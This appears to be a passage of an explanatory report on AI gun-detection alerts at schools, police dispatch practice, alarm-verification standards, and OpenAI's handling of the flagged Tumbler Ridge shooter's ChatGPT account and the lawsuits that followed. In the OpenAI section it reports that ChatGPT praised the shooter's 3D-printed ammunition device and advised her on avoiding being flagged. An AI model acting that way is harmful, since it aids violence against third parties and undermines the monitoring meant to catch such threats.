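The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. This is the most useful possible safeguard because it would work even if everyone at the school had made a mistake.

Cancelling an alert depends on the dispatcher knowing that the report began as one. The precinct at Kenwood heard about a suspicious person with a weapon, which a passer-by could equally have reported. Dispatchers should therefore ask callers whether they saw the gun themselves or in a picture, and when. The dispatch system could also show any alert from the same address in the past hour. With one alert per school every two weeks, a recent alert would appear by coincidence in only about 0.3% of unrelated calls.

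Dispatchers shouldn't dismiss a call just because it matches a cancelled alert, since a real gunman may have set off that alert. If the caller has seen a gun in person, police should go whatever the alert's status. If the caller has seen only the picture from the alert, the dispatcher should call the person in charge of the alert.

The check needs a time limit so that it doesn't delay the response to a real attack. If the dispatcher can't get an answer in about 15 seconds, officers could set off while the dispatcher keeps trying. The dispatcher should tell them that nobody has confirmed the alert, and they can still turn back if it proves false. At Kenwood, police had four minutes to check between the principal's report and the dispatch time given in the complaint, and another two before the first officer arrived.

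The screenshot that the principal allegedly sent was also 13 minutes old by then. Allen says he had finished the chips and put the bag in his pocket when police arrived. A person with a gun could have left in that time, so an old picture is weak evidence of where the danger is now.

### After hours and drills

Omnilert's software ran at Kenwood after school hours, so a district needs someone responsible for alerts whenever its cameras are analysing video. Review worked at 7 p.m. that Monday, when three people responded within two minutes. The weak point was communication with the police. The resource officer called the local precinct because the school day had ended, and the precinct either didn't know about the cancellation or didn't act on it. The principal also reported trying to contact safety staff at some point. A single phone number, answered at all hours, would have worked for both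 of them.

The district also needs a rule for alerts that nobody answers. Treating an unanswered alert as cancelled could mean ignoring a real gun, while treating it as confirmed would send police to at least 99 harmless alerts for every real one in Baltimore County, based on the inspector general's figures. Calling a second person before calling the police would usually avoid both mistakes. Hawaii's officials had the same problem when FEMA did not answer the telephone on a Saturday morning.

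Drills should cover cancellations as well as emergencies. A district could send a test alert, cancel it, and time how long it takes all recipients to acknowledge the cancellation. Someone could then report the cancelled alert to a dispatcher who knows that a test will take place that week, to see whether the dispatcher finds the cancellation. The person running the test must stay on the line to make sure no officers are sent.

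Hawaii's false warning began as a drill, so tests need clear labels. KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC advised emergency workers to stop using the words "This is not a drill" in exercises. A district should also send test alerts from an account that cannot reach patrol officers.

The state inspector general recommended that Baltimore County's school system train its executives and the county police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Investigators could not verify the first round of training because attendance logs were missing, so the district should also record who attends.

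### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert told CBS News after the stop that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review, and that its involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved. The superintendent similarly said the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending an alert for humans to check.

Both are right about what happened up to 7:06 p.m. The software sent its alert for review, and the district's reviewers cancelled it quickly. The county councilman who had asked for a review later said the district and police had shown him examples of Omnilert helping prevent bad outcomes, but he did not describe them.

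The defence doesn't work for what happened after that. The superintendent described a process in which police respond only after someone verifies that a threat is credible. Nobody at the district had verified this one, so the process failed by the superintendent's own description. Omnilert's staff had also made a mistake when they reviewed the picture and forwarded a bag of chips as a gun.

According to the complaint, Omnilert's product sent both the alert and the cancellation as text messages, the alert could apparently still be viewed after the cancellation, and the district chose who would receive alerts. If that is accurate, the company and the district both had the means to make the mistake less likely, although Omnilert could reply that it doesn't control what a principal does with an alert. A buyer should decide in advance who will test how the whole chain works.

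The district's announced changes are mostly training and reminders. Administrators are to contact senior district staff directly if they have concerns, and the police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These changes should help, but they rely on people remembering the rule during the few minutes when they believe a student has a gun. Following the inspector general's advice to reconsider how many people receive alerts would reduce that reliance.

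None of these measures would prevent a mistaken response to an alert that reviewers have confirmed. The false alarm that led police to search Parkville High School came on 7 November 2025, two days after a staff safety meeting about the system, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025). Nobody has reported that anyone cancelled that alert before the police arrived.

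## Matching the response to the evidence

When nobody has cancelled an alert, someone can check the video again, call the school, send a member of staff, lock the doors, send an officer to watch from a distance, or send officers with guns drawn to stop the person. A district that has planned only for ignoring an alert or making an armed stop will have to choose between the two even when the evidence is doubtful.

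### Six possible responses

These are roughly in order of force:

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Cost of delay if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Look again at the video or another camera | Seconds of a reviewer's time, and some loss of privacy | Every later step may start late |
| Call the site | A few minutes of staff time | Nobody learns what people in the building can see |
| Send staff to look | Perhaps ten minutes, and an awkward conversation | Small, since unarmed staff can't stop a gunman and may get shot |
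| Lock the doors | Lost lessons, frightened children and parents | An attacker can walk into occupied rooms |
| Send an officer to observe | Up to an hour of police time, and a small risk that a meeting goes wrong | Nobody able to stop an attack is nearby when it starts |
| Send armed officers to stop someone | Handcuffs, lasting fear and a small chance of a death | More people may be shot before police arrive |

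Locking the doors does far less harm than an armed stop, and it can work in seconds. The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025), written for companies that monitor alarms, defines a lockout as locking a school's outside doors while it carries on mostly as usual. In a lockdown, staff lock the classrooms too. If the possible gun is outside, as at Kenwood, a lockout causes almost no disruption. But if Baltimore County locked down for every alert, the average school would do so about once every two weeks, and teachers might stop taking lockdowns seriously.

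Sending a teacher to look makes sense only when the object is almost certainly harmless, such as a clarinet on a dress-up day. When there is more doubt, an officer can watch from a distance. At Kenwood, where Taki Allen says he had already pocketed the crisp packet, an officer across the car park would have seen four teenagers waiting for a ride. The officer couldn't have ruled out a gun in a pocket, but could have talked to the students without pointing a weapon at them.

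A school can use several responses at once. It can lock its outside doors while a reviewer opens a second camera, and an officer can start driving while the dispatcher calls the school.

### Burglar alarms and Salt Lake City's rule

Police have spent decades responding to unreliable burglar alarms. Between 94% and 99% of the alarms that US police respond to are false, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). Owners forget their codes, and sensors malfunction. In a British study, insects set off 30% of alarms and pets another 10%. Alarms make up 10–20% of calls to US police, and each usually takes two officers 20 minutes.

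Many police departments coped with false alarms by responding slowly to every alarm, including real ones. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) describes responses that took up to 40 minutes, officers growing complacent, and the risk of injury while driving to calls. In 2000, the city's police responded to 9,439 alarms, of which 64 were valid.

On 1 December 2000, Salt Lake City began requiring verification before police respond, a policy known as verified response. The alarm company sends a private guard, who calls the police if there are signs of a crime. Police then treat the call as top priority. Guards must obey traffic rules and are not supposed to confront intruders unless lives are in danger. The rule exempts panic, hold-up and duress alarms, which people set off by hand.

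Police responses fell to 898 in 2001. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* reports that 8,482 officer hours were saved in the first year, or about an hour for each response avoided. The city had already tried permits, warnings, fines and suspensions, with only a modest effect.

Figures in Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarms Drop 88% in Salt Lake City* suggest that the rule did not leave real burglaries undiscovered. In the first three months, guards asked for police 31 times, 15 for burglaries and 16 for doors that users had left open. Precision therefore rose from under 1% to about 48%. The 15 burglaries equal a rate of 60 a year, close to the 64 valid alarms that police found in 2000, although three months is a short period.

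The longer-term benefits are less certain. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities that had no such rule and estimated that the difference in policy lowered burglaries by 26%, but they do not claim causation, because the data are limited. Recorded burglaries rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002 and did not fall below the 2000 figure until 2007. The safest conclusion is that verification did not cause a lasting rise in burglary.

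The evidence on response times has a similar weakness. The average time from dispatch to arrival for the most urgent calls fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 11 minutes 12 seconds in 2001, then to 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002. Nearly all the reduction in alarm calls came in 2001, so the rule explains the larger fall in 2002 less well. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adapt, but also note that road expansion may have eased traffic. The police claimed an improvement of nearly one minute.

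Results elsewhere depended on how firmly cities applied the policy. Responses to false alarms fell by 97% in two years in Milwaukee, but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado. Broomfield let officers respond to unverified alarms when they had time and rarely fined anyone.

The kind of verification also matters. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that in four police forces, 80% to 96% of alarms that operators had verified only by listening to live sound were still false. Requiring companies to telephone two numbers before calling police cut alarm calls by about 25% to 40%, while requiring checks in person or by video cut them by roughly 90%.

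### Objections to verified response

The Utah Alarm Association bought full-page newspaper advertisements against the rule, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Utah Police Say Alarm Association's Efforts to Halt New False Alarm Law*. *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, a 2006 SecurityInfoWatch column by an alarm monitoring professional, argued that such laws do little to make the public feel safer and even less to reduce crime.

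The alarm industry had a financial stake in the rule. Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City were 62% lower in the five years after the rule than in the five years before it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, however, cites local industry representatives who reported that sales were similar to before and that revenue from verification charges was higher. Some buyers may have stopped registering their alarms, which could explain the difference.

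Residents had their own reasons to object. They pay for a guard, although the police department said the extra cost for most was as little as $5 a month. They may also expect police to come when an alarm sounds. Security Systems News' *AIREF study pans verified response* reports that 65% of 515 registered voters surveyed in Salt Lake City disapproved of the policy. An alarm industry foundation paid for the survey, and only 20% of respondents knew about the ordinance, so most were judging a rule they had just heard of.

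Stan Martin, who represented an alarm industry coalition in a dispute over a similar rule in Sandy Springs, Georgia, raised a more serious concern, telling The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, "It's a terrible risk if people choose to respond to their own alarms." Salt Lake City's use of guards reduces this risk, but a sparsely populated area may not have enough customers to support a guard service.

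Like burglar alarms, gun alerts come from machines and are nearly always false, but like panic alarms, they may mean that someone's life is in danger. Salt Lake City kept sending police to panic and hold-up alarms without verification, even though these were also about 99% false, with 48 valid alarms among 4,678 responses from 2001 to 2007. The department was therefore willing to make about 100 wasted trips for each real emergency.

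A wasted trip to a bank mostly takes up police time, but officers who expect an armed teenager may draw guns on a harmless one. That danger is a stronger reason to grade gun alerts than the time spent on false ones. If Baltimore County's police spent an hour responding to each of its roughly 4,400 false alerts a year, the work would take up about two officers' time, which the county could manage.

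Guards can't check on a possible gunman the way they check a broken window, so verification has to come from cameras, people already on the site, or police who keep their distance.

### How the alarm industry scores a burglary

Verified response divides alarms into those that police should answer and those they should not. The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, 2024) has five levels. Every burglar alarm starts at Level 1, and the monitoring company's operator moves it up or down as evidence comes in.

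| Level | What the operator knows | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no emergency, for example because the owner has cancelled the alarm | Does not call police |
| 1 | A sensor went off, and little else | Tries to reach the customer's contacts, then calls police unless someone clears the alarm |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably is, with unknown intent | Tries the contacts, then calls police and reports the person's presence |
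| 3 | There is a threat to property, such as broken glass or an obvious crime | Tries the contacts first, or calls police immediately where local rules and the customer's instructions allow it |
| 4 | There is a threat to life, such as gunshots or someone threatening a person with a weapon | Calls police immediately |

Customers' instructions alone can't raise the level, so a shopkeeper can't get a faster response by asking the company to report every alarm as Level 4. The operator tells the dispatcher the level at the start of the call, for example "Intrusion Alarm Level 2 with confirmed Human Presence". If the operator later learns that there is no emergency, the company must contact the police to try to cancel the response.

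Companies that follow the standard must check a random sample of their alarms at least every 90 days. If fewer than 80% were assigned the right level, they must retrain staff or fix whatever else caused the errors. The Monitoring Association's web page, *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*, lists nine certified monitoring centres, including those of ADT and SimpliSafe.

The levels describe the evidence and leave the police to decide on the response. But they do not give the probability that an alarm is real. A Level 2 alarm might involve a burglar one time in ten or nine times in ten, and each city would have to work out the rate from its own records.

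### The industry's version for guns

The Monitoring Association's gun-detection equivalent, approved in July 2025, uses groups instead of levels:

- **Group A:** a person or software has confirmed that someone is shooting.
- **Group B:** a weapon is present, and a person has confirmed it.
- **Group C:** a system has detected a weapon or gunshot, but nobody has checked.
- **Group D:** there are signs of a threat, such as a lockdown alarm or software that has detected someone claiming to have a gun.
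- **Group E:** the evidence does not justify calling police.

For Groups A to D, operators call the police first and contact the site afterwards, at a time that depends on the customer's instructions or the company's policy. If they learn earlier that there is no threat, they can downgrade the alarm. Still, operators call the owner before the police for an ordinary burglar alarm, while a gun alert that no human has seen can go straight to the police.

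The model script for Group C makes this worse by calling the alert an "(Analytics Confirmed) Active Threat Notification, Weapon Detected". A dispatcher who hears "confirmed" may not realise that nobody has looked at the picture. For Group B, one definition requires a person to confirm the weapon, but the processing steps accept "humans or analytics".

Human confirmation can be weak evidence even when a person really did review the alarm, so a dispatcher needs to know more than whether a review took place. If Omnilert's reviewers had treated the Kenwood image as a Group B alarm and followed the standard's default steps, they would have reported a weapon to the police before the school district's staff could cancel the alert.

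The standard is voluntary, and written instructions for a particular site override it, so a district can insist on its own review. It may need to, because the published list of committee members includes alarm companies, police organisations and 911 officials, but not Omnilert, ZeroEyes or any school district.

A better scale for schools would tie each level of evidence to a response:

| Level | Evidence | Response |
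|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reviewer or the school has explained the object | Cancel the alert and notify everyone who received it |
| 1 | Software has flagged an object | A reviewer looks at video and other cameras |
| 2 | A reviewer thinks it may be a gun, and the school has not explained it | Lock the outside doors, call the school and send an officer to observe |
| 3 | A reviewer clearly sees a gun, or someone on site reports one, but the person is not threatening anybody | Lock down and send officers immediately, who approach from cover and keep checking |
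| 4 | Someone is aiming at a person or shooting | Lock down and send every available officer without further checks |

If neither the first reviewer nor a backup answers a Level 1 alert, it should move to Level 2, which sends an officer to look but not to make an armed stop. The district should also publish how many alerts at each level were real. Without those figures, the most nervous reviewer's judgment could become the standard for Level 3.

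### What officers hear on the way

The first officer at Kenwood was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools. That description did not mention that the report came from camera software, that the picture was 19 minutes old when the officer arrived, or that reviewers had cancelled the alert.

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver and a former police officer, tested how much such descriptions affect what officers do. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the fullest account of the design. About 300 serving officers from 18 agencies in two states took part, averaging 11 years on the job. Each stood in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard a call about a man walking around a house and looking in the windows.

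About 100 officers heard nothing more. Half of the others heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. All the officers then saw a video of a man with his hands in his jacket pocket. For about half the officers, he quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it at them as if to film. For the rest, he pulled out a handgun and pointed it as if to shoot.

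When the man pulled out a phone, 28% of the officers who had heard no update shot him, compared with 62% of those who had heard that he seemed to have a gun and 6% of those who had heard that he was on the phone. Each figure comes from about 50 officers, so the first two could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, Taylor attributed the result to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that fits what they already believe.

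Every officer who faced the gun shot the man, whatever the dispatcher had said. The gun update therefore produced many more mistaken shootings without increasing the number of correct ones. It may still have helped officers fire sooner. Taylor noticed informally that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun.

*Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police training, cites an experiment in which suspects took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers who already had their guns aimed took 380 milliseconds to fire back. A dispatcher who wrongly reassures officers can delay their reaction further and get one of them killed.

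The officers in Taylor's study faced a sudden movement that looked like an attack, and most people police stop never make one. The simulator may also have led officers to expect a shooting. But mistakes are also common in other realistic tests. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 25 of 122 participants shot a bystander who quickly pointed a phone at them while saying they were recording.

Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, found a similar effect in a simpler computer task. Students and police officers decided whether to shoot men pictured holding guns or harmless objects. They were more likely to shoot an unarmed man when advance information had wrongly described him as armed. The researchers had warned them that the information was not always correct, and several participants said they had tried to ignore it.

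Frayne and Clawson (2023), in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, object that such tasks leave out the suspect's behaviour, which in Frayne's experience matters most. Frayne, a retired police superintendent who works for a company that sells dispatch procedures, argues that dispatchers should collect fuller descriptions. That would help with gun alerts too, since "holding something at his side" gives an officer a clearer idea of the situation than "armed".

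The first description can also affect how officers judge a scene after they arrive. Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarises a study by Jessica Gillooly of more than 20,000 calls to a Michigan dispatch centre. The study compared 31 call-takers by how readily they gave similar calls high priority. When the more alarmist call-takers handled a call, officers were six times as likely to rate it as high priority themselves if it concerned mental health, and twice as likely if it concerned an assault. The study did not establish whether the officers also used more force.

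Johnson and colleagues proposed that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and pass the answer to officers. They cite the death of Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol whom a police officer shot in 2014 within seconds of arriving. The 911 caller had said the pistol was "probably fake" and Rice was "probably a juvenile", but the dispatcher did not pass either statement on to the officer.

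For a Level 2 gun alert, a dispatcher could say:

> We have a report of a possible handgun outside the main entrance of Northfield High School. It comes from camera software, not a witness. A company reviewer thinks it may be a gun. The school has not confirmed it, and we are calling them now. The picture is three minutes old and shows four teenagers sitting together. One, in a dark hoodie, is holding something in his right hand but not pointing it at anyone. We have no reports of shots or injuries. Keep your distance and observe until I update you.

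The message takes about half a minute to read aloud, and officers can listen while they drive. It reminds them that there may be a gun, so it doesn't offer the false reassurance that slowed some of Taylor's officers. It also gives them a way to deal with the uncertainty. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time to evaluate a situation before they have to decide.

Dispatchers who must state an alarm's source and review status will also notice when they don't know them, and can ask while officers are still on their way.

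Nobody in Taylor's experiment heard a message like this one, so its effect on shootings is unknown. Participants in the computer task made mistakes even after a general warning, which suggests that adding "unconfirmed" to "man with a gun" would not be enough. Police departments could test alternative messages in the simulators they already use for training.

### When seconds count

Gun detection companies promote their products as fast. Omnilert (2024) advertised one product integration as a way to "Maximize Critical Seconds in Active Shooter Incidents". On this view, any extra check gives an attacker more time, and with a five-level scale, people could die while others argue about which level applies.

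This objection is right about a shooting in progress, so Level 4 requires no further checks. It is much weaker for an image of someone sitting with an object that is hard to identify. Most alerts are like that or less alarming, and the person may stay there for some time.

Grading the response need not delay officers much, even when the gun is real. An officer who set off for Kenwood as soon as the alert came in would have arrived at about the time the review finished, and could have waited nearby for the result and then left.

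Treating every alert as an emergency also eventually slows the police response. In Salt Lake City, calls about real burglaries used to wait behind thousands of false alarms, and officers had grown complacent. If police raced to a school for every alert in Baltimore County, they would probably slow down too, and would then arrive late when there was a real gun.

Some attacks, like the one at Antioch, end before police can arrive. Locking classroom doors is faster and protects people who are not yet in the attacker's path. If speed is the priority, the first response to a clear picture of a gun should be to lock the doors.

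The hardest case is a person who is clearly carrying a gun towards a school but has not yet threatened anyone. Waiting two minutes for a second review could let that person inside. The industry's rule of calling police first makes sense here, so a Level 3 response includes sending officers and locking down the school at the same time. Meanwhile, the reviewer keeps watching and the dispatcher passes on any changes.

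## Deciding whether to report a threat found in private conversations

A camera reviewer can settle most doubts by looking again, and the five-level scale above relies on that. Someone reviewing a chatbot conversation already knows exactly what the user typed but has to predict whether the user will act on it, and looking again can't settle that.

Reviewers also seldom find out whether they were right. When ZeroEyes reported the clarinet, everyone knew within minutes that it was a clarinet. But if police visit a user who then attacks nobody, the visit may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have been going to attack anyone. A reviewer who dismisses a case usually hears no more about it unless it ends up in the news.

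Most violent talk is not followed by violence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 users a year write something that reads like a plan to kill, and 50 of them go on to try. Reviewers who read each user's whole history might pick out a group 100 times as likely to attack as the average user. Even in that group, 19 out of 20 people would not attack anyone.

### The account that OpenAI banned

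In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of staff debated whether to tell the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not report it.

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in north-eastern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to iNFOnews' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack*.

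In this case, human reviewers looked at what the software found, and the dispute is about what happened next. The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). If so, better detection would not have helped, because the warning reached the people who could act on it.

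Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban. British Columbia's government alleges that she did so through another account, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's figures, which Infobae cites, show her still sending about three messages a day from November 2025. Mother Jones later published some of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), and in another it advised her on how to avoid being flagged.

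A ban enforces the company's terms of use but does little to protect anyone else. The user can open another account, now knowing which messages attract attention, and the company may not realise it is the same person.

Two facts support OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar. Her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day afterwards, and none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The fall in use is weak evidence of safety, since someone who has finished planning may have less to ask. The lack of any mention of the school matters more, because police who received a report in June 2025 would have had no named target. But they would have had her name and a small town, and could have asked whether there were guns in the house.

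### OpenAI's rules before and after the attack

OpenAI published a short description of its rules in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), two months after it banned the account. It published a fuller version in April 2026, two months after the attack.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A small team that can ban accounts | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation of the most serious cases, with help from mental health and behavioural experts |
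| Test for telling police | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not discussed a target, means or timing |
| If the case meets the test | OpenAI "may refer" it | OpenAI notifies police |
| Self-harm | No referral to police, out of respect for privacy | Crisis resources for the user, and in rare cases an alert to a teenager's parents |

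The most important change is in the second row. Under a strict reading of "imminent", a user has to say roughly when the attack will happen, while the newer rules let reviewers infer a risk from the rest of the conversation. OpenAI has said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under guidelines it adopted after June 2025, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

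The test still includes the word "imminent," which fits this decision badly. Imminence should determine how quickly police respond, but it matters much less to whether they should hear about the danger at all, since an attack eight months away would kill just as many people and leaves more time to prevent it. Police should respond gently to distant threats, because predictions get less reliable further ahead, people calm down, and police have few powers over someone who has only talked. But police can't respond even gently if the company reports nothing.

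Waiting for a clearer sign makes sense only if the company keeps watching the user. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, which cut off its best source of further evidence. In practice it was choosing between reporting her in June and probably never reporting her. A company that wants to wait would do better to have a reviewer reread the account each week than to ban it, although it would still be serving someone it suspects of planning violence.

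OpenAI treats self-harm differently because the person at risk is the user, who has confided in the chatbot and may stop doing so if the police turn up. But many people who attack others also intend to die, as Van Rootselaar did. A reviewer who classifies a conversation as a suicide risk therefore needs to check it for threats to other people too.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes further changes the company made in 2026. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The parental alert is more useful than ending chats because it reaches someone who can check the teenager's bedroom. Ending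 chats has the same weakness as banning accounts unless a person also reads the chats.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without earlier totals, nobody can tell whether the new rules changed anything. It would also help to know how many cases reviewers considered but did not refer, since a case like Van Rootselaar's would be among them.

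OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. OpenAI sent information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reported his arrest on 27 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

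According to the police, the farmer spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then die. The Kyrgyz site VB.KG's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT* reports that he had set 20 June as the deadline for killing the boy. Officers searched his home and found bottles of unidentified substances and a noose. They held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put the arrest within a day or so of the deadline.

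The farmer's lawyer says he was writing nonsense to a chatbot and had done nothing to act on it. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is a good one whether or not the man was dangerous, because the replies would show whether the conversation was role-play and whether the chatbot was encouraging him. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله* reports that prosecutors had brought no formal charges, since Brazilian law does not usually punish preparation alone.

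The messages included a claim the police could check. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes the farmer as telling ChatGPT that he had offered a man 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the man had refused because the victim was a child. Finding that man would show that the farmer had gone well beyond fantasy, while the defence would be more believable if no such man existed. Until investigators establish which is true, the case resembles an unconfirmed ShotSpotter alert, and it is premature to count it as a disrupted plot.

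OpenAI's other link is to a report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* probably describes the same case, in which a user had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. The FBI told local police in May. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. At one point he wrote that he would kill her "by the end of this month". If he wrote that in March, the deadline had passed before local police heard about him.

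A third case, in Strasbourg, shows what a mistaken or excessive response can look like. Particle News reports that on 3 April 2026, after the FBI alerted the French authorities, the police tactical unit RAID arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities hospitalised him against his will after his release from custody. Someone may well have needed to check on him, but that did not require a unit trained for hostage situations.

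### The lawsuits and Canadian law

Victims and their families began suing OpenAI in a California federal court in April 2026. Students and staff from the school filed 30 more suits in September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed the company for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district sued on 21 September, and by November there were 41 suits.

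The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew enough to call the police and did not and, separately, that ChatGPT is a defective product that encouraged a violent user. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses the company of negligence and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and wants a court order to prevent another such tragedy as well as money towards a new school. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". That is unproven, but a company whose reviewers see a great deal of violent talk could plausibly have that worry.

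OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the suits. It argues that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and that the company had no legal duty to warn the police. It also wants British Columbia's courts to hear the case. The province replied that the most important evidence is in the United States, according to Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. Damages would probably be much smaller in Canada. The judge is due to hear that motion on 17 December.

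A company's internal threshold for reporting threats does not settle what the law requires, as the lawyer Jung Ho-sun points out in a column for the South Korean site iNews24, 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. The column also notes that OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Jung finds it paradoxical that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts confirm that, some companies could protect themselves by searching less, unless the law requires them to search.

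On 3 December the judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law as reasons to keep the logs sealed, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for that, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

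Outsiders will therefore be able to judge the messages for themselves, but they already know what happened afterward. A fairer test would remove the names, mix the June 2025 conversations with a few hundred others that reviewers flagged that month, and ask experienced threat assessors which users they would report. OpenAI's decision was bad if the assessors picked Van Rootselaar and only a handful of others, but if they picked half the users, the company faced a much harder choice than it will seem from the logs alone.

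A Canadian federal bill for an Online Harms Act lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge ministers to cover consumer chatbots in a new version. British Columbia's former attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes their technology contributes to. That change would address what a chatbot tells a user, but might not apply to a company that fails to report a user. Sharma's party then lost power, and on 19 November she was still urging her successors to continue the lawsuit and the campaign to change the code.

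### The therapist's duty to protect

California courts have faced a similar question about psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

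In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step, depending on the case. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

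Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, has invoked this duty against OpenAI. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that the company answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A therapist has clinical training, treats perhaps a few dozen people at a time and can ask a patient face to face what he meant, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read the words of strangers. But the reviewers have a complete written record and can consult experts before deciding, which OpenAI says they do.

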